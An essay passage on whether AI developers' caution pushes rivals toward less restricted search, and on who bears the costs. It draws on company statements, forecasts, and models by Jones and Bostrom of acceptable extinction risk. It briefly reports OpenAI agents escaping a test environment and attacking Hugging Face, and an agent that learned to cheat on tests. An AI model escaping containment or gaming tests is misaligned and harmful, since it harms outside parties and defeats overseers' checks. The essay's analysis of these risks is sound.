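The founders' stated reasons for starting Ineffable don't include a rival's caution. Silver and Sutton had already argued that human judgement limits what AI can discover. Another of Ineffable's investors calls the company the next logical step in a decade of removing human assumptions from AI, and Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) traces that decade back to Silver's earlier work. Silver might well have founded the company even if every other developer had been reckless.

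Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, co-wrote the 2020 paper with Ecoffet and Lehman on the tension between creativity and control. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons: the benefits outweigh the risks, someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, and open-ended methods can help make AI safer by searching for its failures. The second reason resembles the competition argument because it implies that abstaining would only change who does the work, but it doesn't depend on anyone else being careful.

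A company has little reason to admit to exploiting a competitor's caution, so this silence is weak evidence. Stronger evidence that caution pushes competitors toward unsteered search would be a developer loosening its restrictions soon after a rival tightened theirs, or a pitch to investors that named a rival's restrictions as the opportunity. Nothing these two companies or their investors have said shows either.

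### Calls to slow down

The larger developers have recently talked more about slowing down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

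In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that greatly speeding up the field may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively. This situation is close to the top row of the payoff table, where each company does what is best for itself and both regret the result.

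But competition does not necessarily widen a search. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI turned to "a small number of very scalable directions" because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He also says the company could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, blames competitive pressure for this choice and would prefer AI that was better at mathematics or medicine. A company racing its competitors may drop its safety restrictions and also stop exploring anything that doesn't help it win. The race would then increase the danger without recovering the discoveries that the restrictions had excluded.

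### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

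Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the median estimate from the group's model, which is that the delay postpones these capabilities by only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. A large training run has stopped, but the research that leads to later models continues.

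Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A company can lose customers by releasing a product six weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes when the most dangerous systems arrive. The forecasters' figure implies that this particular act of caution gave rivals very little advantage in the longer race. It also gave the world very little extra time, though Anthropic may make progress on security and alignment in those weeks.

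Some people doubt that the six-week pretraining pause was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another pointed to sacrifices that would be harder to fake, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

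Slowing a training run also differs from narrowing a search, because the delay changes when Anthropic trains its model without limiting what the model may try afterwards. A developer could wait six weeks and then let its system explore anything, or tightly restrict a search without delaying it.

Anthropic's other experiment comes closer to narrowing because it temporarily rules out one use of a new model. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. On these estimates, a short limit on what new models may do matters more than a longer pause in training one of them.

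Nobody can yet tell how competitors will respond, since Amodei announced both measures only on 30 November.

### Whether the total risk rises

Even if rivals do steer less, the total risk can still fall. Suppose that two materials companies each run 1,000 experiments a year, and that four in every 1,000 cause an accident, which makes eight accidents. One company narrows its search, cuts its rate to one in 1,000, and loses half its work to the other. The number of accidents becomes

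$$500 \times 0.001 + 1{,}500 \times 0.004 = 6.5.$$

The rival has taken over a lot of work, but there are still fewer accidents than before. The rival would cancel the benefit only if it also became more careless and its accident rate rose above five in 1,000.

The result is different if the rival was more dangerous to begin with. If ten in every 1,000 of its experiments cause an accident, the total rises from 14 to 15.5 accidents when the work moves to the rival, although neither company has become more careless. The competition argument is strongest when a careful developer would lose work to a much less careful one.

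A commenter on Anthropic's delay used similar reasoning to defend the company's refusal to stop on its own. The commenter argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then leaving the race is a bad bet. The arithmetic is sound, but any developer can claim the 80% for itself, and they can't all be the safest. The argument also applies only to leaving the race altogether. A developer that restricts only its most dangerous experiments stays in the race and may lose very little of its work.

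### Lowering the price of caution

Narrowing the search isn't always a handicap, and the argument that caution pushes competitors toward unsteered search depends on it being one. MONA's programs did better than the ordinary agent's on tests the researchers had held back, because the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Pachocki says training on human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, so at least one method of rewarding what people approve of helped create a commercial product.

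An accident can also delay a company more than a precaution would. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. If narrowing the search improves a product, a company will do it even if it doesn't care about safety. A rival with a wider search is more likely to pull ahead where the score is exact, as with computer-checked proofs.

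Customers may also pay for predictability. A laboratory manager might prefer a system whose proposals the chemist can check, even if a competing system occasionally finds something better. Amodei makes a broader claim, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

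Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to act on its mission. His evidence is one executive's experience, without figures. But he does describe a mechanism by which a company that loses sales through caution may win better staff, which the payoff table leaves out. The practices that spread this way are likely to be ones applicants can see, and applicants may never find out which experiments a company's materials system is allowed to run.

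Shared rules address the problem more directly. In the top row of the payoff table, going wide is worth 1 more than staying narrow whatever the rival does, so any penalty larger than 1 for going wide would keep both companies narrow, and each would get 5 instead of 2. If only one company faced the penalty, that company would stay narrow while its rival went wide, and its payoff would fall to 1.

Pachocki wants the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory standards for further development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Amodei proposes a law with risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on self-improvement, which might start as a 60-to-90-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that a wait that long would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

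National rules don't bind foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He opposes stopping AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If they are right, a domestic law can remove the competitive disadvantage of modest caution, but not of the long slowdown they consider necessary.

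A rule about narrowing the search would also be harder to check than a rule about pace. Outsiders may notice a huge training job, but a restricted search and an unrestricted one can use the same computers for the same time. An inspector would need to see what the system is rewarded for, which proposals people rejected, and whether the company ran them anyway. Amodei's proposed law would put independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which might be enough. Companies would be less willing to give a foreign inspector that access, because the records of a search would also reveal what it has discovered.

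## Who bears the cost of narrow and wide search

The company that runs the materials system decides how widely it searches, because the company sets the rewards, bans the dangerous chemicals and hires the chemist who approves the experiments. The company's customers and neighbours have little say, and people not yet born have none, yet they can all gain from what the system discovers or suffer from what goes wrong.

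### Who pays for a narrow search

A narrow search may cost the developer sales but also spares it some accidents, while customers with unusual needs may be worse off with no benefit in return. In an earlier example, training raised the system's preference for a familiar oxide over an odd alloy from ten to one to a hundred to one. If those are the only two options, a customer who needs the oxide now gets it in 99% of proposals instead of 91%, but a customer who needs the alloy has to go through about 101 proposals to find it instead of 11. If most customers want the oxide, satisfaction scores go up, so the developer has little reason to notice the problem.

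If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, finding it two years late means about 2,000 deaths that it would have prevented. Patients may never know what they lost and can't complain about a molecule the system never proposed, whereas victims of a laboratory explosion know who harmed them and can sue. A developer that responds to complaints will therefore hear much more about its accidents than about the discoveries it missed.

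### Scientists blocked by an AI company

Recent cases in biology show an AI company deciding which research its system will help with. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked accounts whose work with its Claude models could support the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. The company described five cases in detail, all involving working scientists. One scientist wanted help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, including ways to enhance those abilities. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The Yeshiva World's *AI BIOWEAPON ALARM* adds that one case involved work intended for a military research institute.

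Anthropic could not tell whether these scientists intended harm, so the cases don't show that it blocked legitimate work. They had also evaded controls that exclude certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research, so their cases are weak evidence of how the company treats scientists who ask openly. The figure of 35 cannot include scientists who never asked because they expected a refusal. To count the scientists who were wrongly blocked, someone would have to find out what each one was doing, and Anthropic could not do that even for the cases it described in detail.

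Even an accurate filter can block many honest people when few users are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 biologists use a system and ten intend harm. A filter that stops nine of those ten and wrongly stops 1% of the others will block about 100 honest scientists, or about 11 for every dangerous user it stops. That may be justified for work on pathogens, since nobody can take back a leaked method, but the honest scientists bear most of the burden. The company could take on more of it by checking credentials and hearing appeals.

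Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required Anthropic to block anyone. The company's staff therefore decided where the approved region ended for these scientists, and another company could draw the boundary elsewhere. The regional controls also prevent scientists in excluded regions from using the system, however harmless their experiments are.

### Who pays for a wide search

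A wide search can harm people who had no part in it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how much freedom OpenAI gave the agents that attacked it.

AI exploration can also harm outsiders when every result is correct. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argue that AI companies are damaging the subject by solving famous problems as a benchmark. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say a solution is useful mainly as a sign of new understanding, which mathematicians then spend years simplifying until a student can learn it from a textbook. Companies often rush to announce results without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. The medallists warn that the ideas never become part of mathematics unless mathematicians are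 willing to do the remaining work.

The mathematician Henry Cohn writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that AI systems solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, and that going through their messy calculations can be extremely slow and unpleasant. "Technical debt" is a programmer's term for hasty work that somebody has to clean up later. Cohn adds that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, even if they understand it better. The AI company gets the publicity for a result that other people have to clean up. Journal editors are already receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. Students may also lose out, since supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and an AI system may solve the problem first.

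The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories within five days, but not all mathematicians accept this account. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two replies that dispute it. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A computer-checked proof would then be another tool to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded sheer output for decades. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions reward.

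The burden seems real, but it depends more on how companies publish their results than on how widely their systems search. Cohn spent many years trying to solve a problem before Maryna Viazovska solved it, and he considers her solution a gain even for himself because it opened up new work. An AI company could produce more of this benefit by explaining its proofs before announcing them. Requiring mathematicians to approve each idea in advance would not reduce the tidying up, since they posed many of these problems themselves.

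The dispute also shows how much an approved region depends on who sets it. An engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true might approve a search that the medallists consider harmful. Cohn replies that people who lack understanding rarely ask the question that would help them most. If he is right, a search that follows only its users' requests will also miss things those users would have wanted.

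### Why a developer's choice differs from society's

A developer that cares only about profit considers just its own gains and losses. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators capture only about 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society, with most of the rest going to consumers. On its own, this would make developers search too narrowly, because they would pay for the extra experiments while others got nearly all the benefit. But developers also escape part of the harm they cause, which pushes them to search too widely.

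Suppose widening the materials search would bring society an expected benefit of $100 million, of which the developer keeps $2.2 million. The table shows how the outcome depends on the expected harm and how much of it the developer has to bear.

| Total expected harm | Developer's share of the harm | Net result for society | Net result for the developer | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
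| $60 million | 10% | +$40 million | −$3.8 million | Stays narrow, too cautiously |
| $60 million | 1% | +$40 million | +$1.6 million | Widens, as society would want |
| $150 million | 10% | −$50 million | −$12.8 million | Stays narrow, as society would want |
| $150 million | 1% | −$50 million | +$0.7 million | Widens, too boldly |

In general, if the developer keeps a share *s* of the benefit *B* and bears a share *h* of the harm *H*, it widens the search when

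$$sB > hH,$$

whereas society gains when *B* > *H*. The developer leans towards caution if *h* is larger than *s*, and towards boldness if *h* is smaller. With Nordhaus's figure, the dividing line is a developer that bears 2.2% of the harm.

The share of harm that a developer bears probably falls as the harm grows. A fire in a developer's laboratory destroys its equipment and injures its staff, so the developer may bear nearly all of the loss. But a company worth $1 billion cannot pay more than that for a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so it would bear at most 0.1% of the loss. The same company could therefore be too cautious about ordinary experiments and too bold about potentially catastrophic ones. Making developers pay for more of the harm would correct their boldness, but it could also make them more cautious about ordinary experiments, unless something like a prize increased their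 reward for discoveries.

Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is an average over many industries. A company with a patent on a successful drug may keep much more of the drug's value, while someone who proves a theorem may keep almost nothing. A developer also counts customers it takes from a rival as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer, so competition encourages developers to be bolder.

The table leaves out that the people who run a company might also die in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful. That reason may not be enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers the launch of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. This is probably because they would risk only the rest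 of their own lives, while humanity would risk its entire future. Better safety techniques could even encourage them to take a gamble they would otherwise have avoided.

### How much risk a society should accept

The economist Charles Jones studied how society would make this decision for itself, counting everyone's gains and losses, if AI could either make people very rich or wipe them out. A search for alloys carries no risk of extinction, but a search for new pathogens or more capable AI might.

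In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, lets society choose how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate *g* and brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

$$v(c) < \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, society should run the AI until growing wealth has raised *v* from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, so society should never start.

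How long the AI should run at the lower risk depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with a number γ. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is about 4%.

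Jones's other model calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest acceptable risk under different assumptions about what AI would bring.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and 200-year lives |
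|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited consumption is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2. In that case a person's well-being is

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c},$$

where *c* is 1 for the average American today and death counts as 0. Well-being is now 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If nothing else changed, a one-in-seven risk of death would cancel the gain. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14, or 7.1%.

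Longer lives make much more difference because they do not lose value in this way. Jones measures both longer lives and the risk as changes in people's chances of dying. The case for accepting a search that might cause a catastrophe is therefore much stronger if the search might also cure ageing than if it would only make people richer.

The model also implies that people with different levels of consumption would disagree about how much risk to take. With γ at 2 and growth of 10% for everyone, the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year. Someone with half the average consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. The decision would affect all three, as well as people not yet born.

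Giving future people more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, greater concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in Jones's example with γ at 2, and towards zero in the limit. This is because extinction would destroy more of what matters. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too.

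That last figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a more cautious society would develop the same medicine a century later, every generation after that would still get the longer lives, and society would have much less reason to risk extinction. Jones acknowledges that society might do better to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include such progress and, after fixing a coding error in 2025, found that some pauses are worthwhile.

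Jones made up the values of δ for illustration, so the figures show how the answer changes but are not advice. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model* calls the model's assumption that society can make a collective decision "a big if". In practice, individual companies make many of these choices.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when it would be best for existing people, leaving out future people, to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so people also die if the launch is delayed. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

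The simplest version assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they can expect to live for another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, an immediate launch increases life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

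The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the risk, waiting is often better, though usually for no more than a few years. Launching early is better if safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, people should develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly to study the actual system before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

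In Bostrom's calculation, a delay also harms some people more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see the benefits, and people with poor lives have less to lose from a gamble, so all of them should prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy and comfortable people would. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour launching sooner. But if nobody gains much from living beyond about 70, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date moves later. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem worthless only because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness.

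The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed to the risk, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people who had refused it. Older people don't necessarily want an early launch, either. Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from one than a younger person in similar health. Yet he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

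Jones and Bostrom both count each person's chance of dying but ignore how the deaths are distributed. By Bostrom's simple rule, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the survivors each lived 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would surely refuse. Jones notes that many people also consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although his model treats them as equal. Allowing for that view would lower the acceptable risks.

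Leaving out future people matters even more. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that finding the best overall date would require considering other important factors, and that he had originally planned to analyse the timing with a focus on reducing existential risk. People alive today may also care about more than their own lifespans. In a discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The paper does consider concern for relatives, but suggests that people's love for their children and for their parents might roughly cancel out.

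The case for an early launch is weaker if longer lives do not depend on superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough from more specialised AI could make the best launch date considerably later, because people would then have time to wait for safety research. A search limited to medicine might provide that breakthrough without the larger risk of launching superintelligence. It would still have to be wide enough to find treatments that today's doctors would not think of, and patients would miss out on those treatments if its developers restricted it too much.
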